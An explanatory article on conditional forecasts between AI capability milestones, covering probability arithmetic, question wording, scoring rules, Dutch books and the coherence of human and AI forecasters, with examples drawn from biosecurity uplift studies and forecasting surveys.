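# Conditional forecasting of AI capability milestones: what reaching one says about another

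## What is a conditional forecast between two AI milestones?

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Researchers who follow AI use such forecasts to connect early results, mostly test scores, with effects that take longer to appear. Suppose milestone A is that a language model scores above a stated mark on a test of virology troubleshooting by the end of 2027. Milestone B is that, by the end of 2028, researchers run a trial and find that novices do laboratory work better with AI than without it. Someone who gives B a 50 percent chance if A happens and a 10 percent chance if A does not happen has made a conditional forecast between the two milestones.

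A milestone is a defined level of AI capability or effect, such that observers can judge whether it has been reached by a given date. The virology test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do a real task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. A is the condition, the milestone the forecaster assumes, and B is the target, the milestone whose probability the forecaster estimates. The baseline forecast is the probability of the target with nothing assumed. A conditional question has two branches, one where the condition holds and one where it does not.

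A conditional forecast depends heavily on the wording of each milestone. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report before the end of 2027 that it has crossed one of its own thresholds for automated machine-learning research. This is a baseline forecast about a report, and a company could build a system that crosses the threshold but report it late.

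"Uplift" needs even more careful definition. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word most often means a change in human performance attributable to AI access, but safety researchers use it in the context of risk, while other researchers use it for any gain in output. The size of the gain also varies with the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one study in which 57 novices answered biology questions at a computer 4.16 times as accurately with AI. In another study it lists, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. A forecaster cannot sensibly estimate the probability of B without knowing which kind of trial counts.

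Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that people in this group usually have ordinary internet access, that search engines now include AI, and that participants could use a chatbot at home. Each of these can reduce the measured uplift even if the model stays the same.

The condition and the target also have to be separate events. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) rules out any condition whose measurement overlaps with the target's. If A includes B, P(B|A) is 1 by logic alone, and the forecast carries no information about AI.

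### The arithmetic

The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that A happens:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The definition works only if P(A) is above zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states. Forecasters seldom divide P(A and B) by P(A). They usually imagine a world in which A has happened and estimate B directly. They can then use the formula to check that estimate against their other estimates.

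Take a forecaster who believes that P(A) = 0.6, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.1. The law of total probability turns these three numbers into a baseline forecast by weighting each branch by its own probability:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

It may help to picture a hundred equally probable futures.

| | Trial shows uplift (B) | No such trial result (not B) | Total |
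|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the benchmark mark (A) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No model passes it (not A) | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Reading along the top row gives P(B|A) = 30/60 = 0.5. Reading down the first column gives the reverse probability, P(A|B) = 30/34, or about 0.88. People easily confuse the two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, about 8 percent of people aged 75 or over in the United States died in 2000, but more than half of all the people who died there that year were 75 or over. Similarly, most futures with a successful trial include a high benchmark score, but only half of those with a high score include a successful trial. Someone who says after a successful trial that the benchmark "predicted" it is quoting the 0.88, while a regulator estimating the chance of a successful trial from a new high score needs the 0.5.

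If A happens, the forecaster's probability of B rises from 0.34 to 0.5. The odds of B, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, rise from 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, to 0.5/0.5, or 1. That is an increase by a factor of 1.94. Bayes' theorem gives the same factor as the probability of A if B happens, about 0.88, divided by the probability of A if B does not happen, about 0.45, when the division is done before rounding.

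Reaching A raises the probability of B only modestly, from 0.34 to 0.5, even though the odds of B are nine times as high if A happens as if it does not. This is because the forecaster already thought A more probable than not, so the baseline of 0.34 is closer to 0.5 than to 0.1. Failing to reach A would be more surprising and would change the forecast more, lowering the probability of B from 0.34 to 0.1. Had the forecaster given A a probability of 0.95, the baseline would have been 0.48, and reaching A would have raised it by two percentage points.

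The two baseline forecasts alone don't determine P(B|A). Suppose a survey reports only that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.34. Then out of 100 equally likely futures, 60 contain A and 34 contain B. Those 34 could all be among the 60 with A, or all among the 40 without it, so P(B|A) could be anything from 0 to 34/60, or about 0.57. If A and B were independent, it would be 0.34.

The range of possible values for P(B|A) narrows when the baselines are higher, and the result can mislead. If P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.7, then P(B|A) has to lie between 0.67 and 0.78, however the milestones are related. Here a conditional probability of 0.7 would mean the milestones are independent, even though it sounds like a strong link. A better measure of the link is the difference between P(B|A) and the baseline P(B), or between P(B|A) and P(B|not A). Even a large difference doesn't show that A helps to bring B about,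 since anything that speeds up AI in general will tend to make both more likely.

Surveys that collect dates for many milestones separately reveal little about the links between them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, checked whether respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence early also expected narrower milestones early. It found no significant correlation, with p-values of about 0.70 and 0.79 in two statistical models. The respondents may have seen no connection, or their answers may have been too noisy to reveal one. Asking respondents for the conditional probability is a more direct way to find out.

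### What can stand as a target

The easiest target to check is another test score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes an unconditional question of this kind, about how long a software task (measured by the time a skilled human needs) the best AI system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours. The survey opened on April 20, and by May 8 the benchmark's maintainers had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Targets like this give forecasters quick and clear feedback. But they cover only test performance, and a forecast from one score to another may reflect only that AI systems improve at many things together.

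A target milestone defined by measured uplift requires somebody to complete a controlled trial with human participants. If nobody does so by the date in the question, the target fails for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. One remedy is to have forecasters assume that the trial takes place. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues told forecasters to imagine that researchers repeated an existing laboratory trial in 2026 with the same design, tasks and sample size but newer models.

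Some conditional forecasts go beyond uplift to harms and benefits in the world. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Policymakers care about such outcomes, but events can hardly ever show whether the forecast was right, because a year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7 percent on one estimate and 98.5 percent on the other.

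The same milestone can be the target in one question and the condition in another. Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 if the repeated trial found that 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Uplift, which was the target in the opening example, is the condition here. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of such forecasts, from benchmark to uplift and from uplift to outbreak, is safe only if the benchmark score gives no further information about outbreak risk once the uplift is known.

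### Dates, arrivals and lags

Both milestones in the opening example have calendar dates. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the same form in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The condition was that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The target was a two-year period before 2029 in which AI progress is at least three times as fast as it was earlier.

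Dates make a question easy to settle, but they do not specify the order of events. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by the beginning of 2027, so on a literal reading the acceleration would begin at about the time AI matches the researchers, or earlier. METR describes the question as being about whether acceleration "follows", but the dated wording does not require the acceleration to come second.

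A dated condition also mixes early and late arrivals. Suppose a forecaster gives a successful trial a 30 percent chance of appearing within one year of the benchmark result and a 50 percent chance within two. The probability of B by the end of 2028 is then 50 percent if a model passes the mark at the start of 2027, but 30 percent if it passes at the end of that year. If the forecaster thinks these two arrival times are equally likely and no others are possible, the answer to the dated question should be 40 percent. If a model passes the mark in January 2028, the case counts as "not A", although a laboratory trial might still succeed before the end of the year.

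The alternative is to ask how probable a successful trial is within two years of the day a model passes the mark, whenever that day comes. This removes the uncertainty about A's date from the answer. But nobody knows in advance when the question will close, and there is no "not A" branch to compare with. Two respondents who give the same number may also be picturing different years, say 2027 and 2050, with different laboratories and laws.

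A probability is also a different thing from a lag. "Fifty percent within two years" is one point on a curve that describes how long B might take after A. "Two years" on its own could be a median, an average or a best guess, and it hides the chance that B never comes at all. The Forecasting Research Institute kept these apart when it asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as a system that outperforms strong professionals on nearly all non-physical work at a bounded cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050. It would be wrong to conclude that experts thought 2050 as probable as not. Taken together, the two medians imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent by 2050, and even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by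 which experts gave a 75 percent conditional probability. (Medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly.)

Subtracting one date from another does not give a lag either. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked some machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations. The survey's designers regarded the two milestones as logically similar, so most of the 77-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions.

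### Early surveys

Researchers have polled one another about machine intelligence since at least the early 1970s, mostly about when it would arrive. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) also asked what would come next. They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In a moment-of-arrival question, they asked respondents to assume that such a system would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty.

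The 75 percent figure depends a good deal on who replied. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90 percent, while the other three groups gave between 50 and 60 percent, with the most-cited AI authors at 50. Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the conference participants were the largest group, with 72 respondents, compared with 29 from the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus declined to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not produce well-founded predictions.

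In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked a broader sample of machine learning researchers similar questions, using a more demanding definition that covered all tasks. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything two years after meeting that definition, and a 20 percent chance of explosive technological improvement during those two years. The middle half of answers to the second question ranged from 5 to 50 percent.

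### What people want from these forecasts

One hope is that conditional forecasts can give early warning, since a benchmark score often appears together with a new model, and any disaster made possible by that model would come later. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes regulation that relies on this gap. An outside or government agency would run AI forecasting systems with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. These systems would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory deploys its model, and the estimate could trigger regulation before anyone sees the dangerous capability in use. Because the condition is a decision, the regulator needs to know what deployment would cause, and an ordinary conditional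 probability is not enough to show that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which regulators set thresholds for measured uplift and government AI institutes also run shared forecasting models.

Forecasts can also stand in for studies that take too long to repeat for every model release. The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues describe had 153 participants, lasted eight weeks and tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. After seeing the result, forecasters gave a median forecast that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts warrant some caution because the median forecast before the first result came out was 27 percent, and the true figure was about 5 percent.

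Of the uses of conditional forecasts, finding out where people disagree depends least on anyone being right. It was also one of METR's stated aims. The forecaster in the earlier example gave P(A) = 0.6, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.1, for a baseline of 0.34. A colleague thinks the benchmark mark is much harder to pass, but that passing it would be much stronger evidence for B, and gives P(A) = 0.2, P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(B|not A) = 0.2. The colleague's baseline is also 0.34, so if a survey covered only B, the two would appear to agree completely.

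Molly suggests that each person break the target down into the conditions that matter most to them, and that the other person then assign probabilities to the same conditions. The exercise can also change a forecaster's own mind. In Molly's illustration, an expert starts with 10 percent for a target, works through a single condition, and finds that the answers imply 13 percent. It can also show that two forecasters disagree about less than it seemed. A third forecaster who accepts the original 0.5 and 0.1 but puts A at 0.9 arrives at a baseline of 0.46 instead of 0.34. The forecasters at 0.34 and 0.46 agree about laboratories and novices and disagree only about whether a model will pass a test, which they will know by the end of 2027.

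## How are the questions asked and the answers scored?

The simplest way to get a conditional forecast is to ask about both outcomes of the condition together. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, calls this a conditional pair. Users create one by linking two ordinary yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the target). Each forecaster then enters the probability that the child resolves yes if the parent resolves yes, and the probability that it does if the parent resolves no.

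*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) gives an example in which the parent question was whether the search engine Bing would have 5 percent of its market by March 2024. The child question was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave Alphabet a 56 percent chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5 percent and a 44 percent chance if it did not. Metaculus encourages pairs in which one event may cause the other and pairs in which a third factor may drive both, so the 12-point gap measures only how strongly forecasters connect the two events.

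Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) applies the format to AI. The series has four pairs, each linking a nearer-term indicator to whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. That outcome is too far off to wait for, but the indicators will resolve much sooner.

The target can also be a date or a quantity. Metaculus still requires a yes-or-no condition, but the forecaster gives a probability distribution for each branch, for example for the year people reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and if it does not. For AI, a forecaster could give one distribution for the date of the first successful laboratory trial if a model passes a virology mark by the end of 2027, and another if no model does. The trial then needs no arbitrary deadline, but the form must let the forecaster enter the probability that no trial ever succeeds.

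### When the judge becomes part of the question

A scenario combines many milestones in one description. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same group of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 in a question more than three pages long. Such a description gives all respondents the same picture. But no detailed scenario is likely to come true in full, so somebody has to decide which of the three best fits what happened.

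The institute had the panel judge which scenario best matched the world. It asked each expert what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, although the experts had estimated a share of votes, not the probability of an event.

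Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert expects 90 percent of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent if it is not. The expected vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the expected value, so this expert should answer 36 percent, even though they believe the chance of rapid progress is 23 percent. If the institute had used absolute error, which rewards reporting the median, the best answer would have been 20 percent.

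One respondent later said that he had misread the question, and others probably had too. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report. It had chosen the design for a reasonable purpose, to measure the panel's accuracy, since nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" until someone rules on whether progress was rapid. The institute could have solved most of the problem by asking each expert for both their own probability, which would stay unscored, and a prediction of the vote.

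### What the condition has to fix

Small differences in the condition's wording also matter. The announcement of conditional pairs words the Bing condition in three ways: at least 5 percent in March 2024, more than 5 percent in March, and 5 percent by March. If Bing's share reached 5 percent in January but was down to 4 percent in March, only the third version would count as a yes.

The milestone "a model passes a virology test" leaves a lot unspecified. The question has to specify the test and its version, because the test's makers may later drop faulty items or add harder ones. It also has to specify who runs the test, because a company testing its own model can give it search tools and many attempts, while an outside group may allow one attempt without tools. The threshold needs a number and a unit, because "expert level" could mean the average expert's score or the best team's.

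Counting internal models affects both when the condition is met and what meeting it implies. A company may have a model for months before anyone outside can use it, including the novices in a trial. A pass by a public model is therefore better evidence that a trial will succeed soon afterwards.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. If a company trains its public model to refuse dangerous virology questions, the refusals will lower the score, even though the underlying model may be able to answer correctly. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do, which matters most if someone steals it or removes its protections, while testing with them comes closer to what an ordinary user would get.

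Finally, the question needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. If that counts as a "no", the "no" branch will include futures with very capable models that nobody tested, which raises P(B|not A). The question writer can instead void both branches. A usable version of the condition might be: "By 31 December 2027, the test's maintainers publish a score of at least 60 percent, on the January 2027 version, for a model available to the public, with its normal safeguards on and one attempt per question; if they test no new model in 2027, the question is void."

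### What people find hard

Even clearly worded questions can be hard to answer. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments that compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, gave the most accurate answers. People also found this method easier than the others, and none of the answers it produced were mathematically impossible. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could improve accuracy further.

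Conditional probabilities did worse, ranking fourth of the six in accuracy and among the worst for coherence, according to *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017). Answers are coherent when they agree with one another under the rules of probability. Joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are high, were the least accurate.

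These results carry over to AI milestones only in part. The participants were business students, and they judged pairs such as height and weight or the prices of different stocks. Those quantities vary continuously, while a milestone is either reached or not. For two yes-or-no events the correlation is

[P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × P(not A) × P(B) × P(not B)]

A forecaster who gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.34 and P(B|A) = 0.5 has implied a correlation of 0.41. With those values of P(A) and P(B), the correlation cannot exceed 0.59, so 0.41 is much closer to the maximum than it looks on a scale from −1 to 1. Few respondents would know this if a survey asked them to estimate the correlation directly. Werner and colleagues also cite studies that found such direct estimates unreliable, even from trained statisticians.

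One wording that Werner and colleagues describe could suit benchmarks better. The forecaster first gives a median for each quantity, such as the best virology score in 2027 and the size of the benefit in a 2028 trial. The forecaster then estimates the probability that the benefit will exceed its median if the score exceeds its own. Someone who sees no connection between the two should always answer 50 percent, so the answer is easy to interpret without knowing any baselines. If the two quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an answer of 67 percent.

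Several errors recur whatever the format. One is the mix-up between P(B|A) and P(A|B) described earlier, which psychologists call confusion of the inverse.

People also tend to overestimate the probability that several things will all happen, and detailed scenarios encourage this mistake. A story in which a model passes a test, a laboratory runs a trial and novices succeed feels more convincing than the statement that novices succeed, because each step explains the next. But each added step can only lower the probability that the whole story happens.

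Ignoring base rates causes the largest errors when the target event is rare. Suppose an epidemic has a 0.3 percent chance in a given year, and some AI milestone is five times as likely to be reached if the epidemic happens as if it doesn't. Reaching the milestone multiplies the odds of an epidemic by five, which raises its probability to about 1.5 percent. A forecaster who forgets the 0.3 percent might treat the odds as five to one and answer 83 percent.

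Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may still make these errors. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging how quantities depend on one another. Superforecasters earn their title mostly on single questions, so their conditional forecasts should be checked separately.

### Do the answers fit together?

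Before any outcome is known, researchers can check whether a forecaster's four answers obey the law of total probability, P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A). The forecaster with P(A) = 0.6, P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(B|not A) = 0.1 should give a baseline P(B) of 0.34. If the same person gives 0.25 elsewhere in the survey, the answers are incoherent by nine percentage points.

The formula doesn't show which answer is wrong. The forecaster could resolve the conflict by raising P(B) to 0.34, lowering P(B|A) to 0.35, or lowering P(A) to 0.375. Changing only P(B|not A) can't resolve it, because P(B|not A) would have to be −0.125. P(A) and P(B|A) already imply a 0.3 chance of both A and B, which is more than the 0.25 the forecaster gave for B overall. A compromise of P(A) = 0.55, P(B|A) = 0.45 and P(B) = 0.29, with P(B|not A) left at 0.1, is also consistent to the nearest percentage point. The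 best repair is to show the forecaster the conflict and ask which number to change.

Another remedy is to have forecasters fill in a table by dividing a hundred futures among "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". If the entries add up to a hundred, every probability calculated from them will be coherent. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that people often judged conditional probabilities inconsistently, but did so significantly less often when they had a joint probability table to help them. The table guarantees only consistency, so someone who knows nothing about AI can still give coherent answers by putting 25 futures in every cell.

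Groups can fail the test even if every member passes it. In this example each row is coherent:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.34 |

Combining the medians gives a baseline of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, but the median baseline is 0.34, because the medians in different columns come from different people. A reader who sees only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that the forecasters were careless. Averaging each column doesn't fix this, because the product of averages is generally not the average of the products.

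Averaging the forecasters' full tables gives a coherent result, but it can create a link that none of them believes in. For example, an optimist might give both A and B a 90 percent chance and a pessimist might give both 10 percent, with each regarding the two milestones as independent. Averaging their tables gives P(A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so P(B|A) is 0.82, while P(B|not A) is 0.18. This link comes entirely from their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Someone who doesn't know which forecaster is right should still expect B more after seeing A.

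### Bets that are called off

Forecasters who bet on incoherent answers can also lose money. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability in terms of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. An example is a ticket that pays $1 if the laboratory trial succeeds, with the price refunded if no model passes the virology mark. A forecaster who would willingly either buy or sell this ticket for 50 cents has a P(B|A) of 0.5.

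If the forecaster with the incoherent answers trades at the prices those answers imply, an opponent can make the four trades below. The figures are the opponent's gains and losses in cents.

| Opponent's trade | A and B | A, not B | B, not A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $1 ticket on B for 25 cents | +75 | −25 | +75 | −25 |
| Sells a $1 ticket on B for 50 cents, called off unless A happens | −50 | +50 | 0 | 0 |
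| Sells a $1 ticket on B for 10 cents, called off if A happens | 0 | 0 | −90 | +10 |
| Sells a 40-cent ticket on A for 24 cents | −16 | −16 | +24 | +24 |
| Total | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 |

The opponent gains nine cents whatever happens, the difference between 0.34 and 0.25. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

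Real markets can offer called-off bets by splitting a dollar. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, uses the example of a war and a movement of troops. A trader exchanges $1 for four tickets, one for each combination of events, and exactly one of them will pay. Dividing the price of "war and troops move" by the price of "troops move" gives the market's probability of war if the troops move. (Whether the gap between two such prices reveals a cause is another matter.)

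Traders in conditional markets have trouble finding people to trade with because there are so many possible questions. N events give roughly N² conditional questions, so a hundred AI milestones would need nearly 10,000 markets, most of which would have no traders. Hanson's market scoring rule addresses this with an automatic market maker that always quotes a price, which anyone can move. With a logarithmic rule, a trader who moves a probability from 0.4 to 0.5 gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 units, if the event happens and loses 0.18 if it does not. The trade is worth making only for someone who thinks the old price was too low. The sponsor pays for the market maker's losses, up to a fixed limit.

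### The branch that never gets a score

Most surveys and websites score forecasts with points, commonly using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

For a conditional pair, Metaculus scores only the branch that occurs. Suppose Bing doesn't reach 5 percent and Alphabet's value falls below $1 trillion. The Brier score for the 44 percent forecast from the "if no" branch would be (1 − 0.44)², or 0.31. The 56 percent forecast from the "if yes" branch gets no score, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Alphabet if Bing had reached 5 percent.

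Under this rule, forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a forecaster who reports q in the "if yes" branch, the expected penalty is P(A) times the expected squared error when A happens, which is smallest when q equals P(B|A). But the incentive shrinks with P(A), because misreporting by an amount d adds P(A) × d² to the expected penalty. An answer that is 20 points off adds 0.04 on an ordinary question, but only 0.0008 if the condition has a 2 percent chance. A forecaster with limited time will sensibly spend it on other questions, and somebody who wants to make an alarming statement about an improbable future can do so with almost no penalty.

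Track records are less informative for the same reason. In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, forecasters answered a new conditional question each week for 14 months, about 60 in all. Each question asked for two probabilities, one if the condition occurred and one if it didn't, so at least half of each person's roughly 120 probabilities could never be scored. If the typical condition had a 10 percent chance, only about six of the "if yes" forecasts would count. The rest of the scored forecasts would be "if no" forecasts, which stay close to the baseline when the condition is improbable. With a baseline of 0.34 and a P(B|A) of 0.7, for example, P(B|not A) is 0.30. A forecaster could therefore do well with little skill at judging the effect of surprising events.

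A single pair can't directly test the gap between the branches, which matters most to anyone looking for a link. Many pairs together can help, since researchers can check whether targets with a 70 percent forecast happen about 70 percent of the time when their conditions are met. This takes longer with AI milestones because the pairs may not be independent. If AI progresses quickly, many conditions will be met at about the same time and many targets will follow, so twenty pairs may give little more information than two or three independent ones.

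Scoring the full table doesn't solve the problem. Under a logarithmic rule, the score for "both A and B" is ln P(A and B), which equals ln P(A) + ln P(B|A). This is the score for the condition plus the score for the branch that occurred, so the forecast for the other branch, P(B|not A), still isn't scored. Some researchers have tried to score it using other people's opinions. In the reciprocal scoring that *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes, teams earn rewards for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives every branch a score, but a belief that all the teams share will score well even if it is false.

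### Are AI forecasters coherent?

AI systems now make conditional forecasts too, and researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial tool that estimates outcomes with and without the condition together, because two separate runs might give inconsistent estimates. When the condition is a decision the user controls, FutureSearch directs the user to a different tool that treats the decision as an intervention.

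Early models gave inconsistent probabilities. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues devised ten consistency checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They counted answers as failing a check if they were at least about as inconsistent as giving 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check that P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B) on 41 percent of question sets drawn from forecasting websites and 66 percent of those drawn from news articles. It failed the check on the formula linking the baseline to the two branches on 47 and 45 percent, respectively.

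Training on forecasting questions makes a model's probabilities somewhat more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced a small model's consistency violations by 15 percent, measured by the profit someone could make by betting against it. Violations fell by 75 percent for the probability of two events both happening, but the model became less consistent about the probabilities that an event will and won't happen.

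The best recent models do far better, at least on constructed problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past reports with a note of which had proved correct. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of a new claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim first if the source was careful and then if it was careless. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate for the claim differed from the one implied by the other three estimates by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

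All seven models were nearly perfect when the records of a made-up problem stated every probability. The largest gaps came when the evidence was in words ("most sources are careful") and the target was a chain of linked claims, which is closer to a question about AI milestones. But Potash's problems had exact answers, and no model had to predict the future.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did use real forecasts. They asked 15 models about daily stock returns and calculated the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In tests on GPT-OSS-120B, questions linking two stocks or two days made the answers less coherent. Adding a recent headline about the company or an irrelevant remark from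 the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, had the same effect.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return at once removed nearly all the incoherence in its answers. This supports asking for both branches and the baseline together, though the result comes from one model and one kind of question.

Coherence is correlated with accuracy. Among the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Within each model Potash tested, the least consistent answers were further from the truth. This is partly unavoidable, since two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be close to it. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more coherent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

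## Which milestones tell forecasters most, and where do experts disagree?

A milestone is informative only if its outcome is uncertain and the forecast for the target depends on that outcome. Nearly everyone expects some AI system to beat today's best virology score by the end of 2027, for example, so a "yes" will hardly change anyone's forecast. An uncertain milestone is also uninformative if the forecaster gives the target the same probability whether or not the milestone is reached. In both cases, the forecaster can answer the conditional question coherently and still learn almost nothing from the result.

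### Measuring what a milestone would teach

Because the baseline is already the weighted average of the two branches, a forecaster can't expect the news to raise the forecast on average. But the forecaster can work out how far the forecast will move, on average, in one direction or the other:

expected movement = 2 × P(A) × P(not A) × |P(B|A) − P(B|not A)|

The product P(A) × P(not A) is largest when P(A) is 50% and falls to zero as A becomes certain or impossible. The last term is zero if the forecast is the same whether or not A happens.

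The table compares two conditions for a target with a baseline of 0.34. One condition is nearly certain and has a large effect, and the other has even odds and a moderate effect.

| | Near-certain condition | Even-odds condition |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| P(B given A) | 0.347 | 0.44 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Gap between branches | 0.327 | 0.20 |
| Expected movement of the forecast | 0.013 | 0.10 |
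| Value of information | 0.0067 | 0.0225 |
| Share of the maximum | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The near-certain condition has the wider gap between its two conditional forecasts, but 98 times out of 100 it resolves as expected and the forecast moves by less than one percentage point. The even-odds condition moves the forecast by ten percentage points either way.

The "value of information" in the table is a more refined measure of the same thing. It is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to improve a forecast about another:

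VOI = P(A) × D(P(B|A), P(B)) + P(not A) × D(P(B|not A), P(B))

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the improvement in expected logarithmic score from replacing an outdated forecast p with the correct one, q. Logarithms matter most when the target is rare. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent is less than one percentage point but a tenfold increase in risk. The logarithmic measure also gives more weight to unlikely but drastic surprises, so the even-odds condition is only about 3.4 times as informative as the near-certain one, even though it moves the forecast almost eight times as far on average.

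Nothing is more informative than learning whether B itself happens. For a baseline of 0.34, that would be worth 0.641 on this scale, and the last row of the table gives each condition's value as a share of that maximum. The shares allow comparisons between people with very different baselines. Someone who gives a disaster a 0.1 percent chance can't expect to learn much, because P(A) × P(B|A) can never exceed P(B). An event that would raise their forecast to 10 percent can have at most a 1 percent chance of happening.

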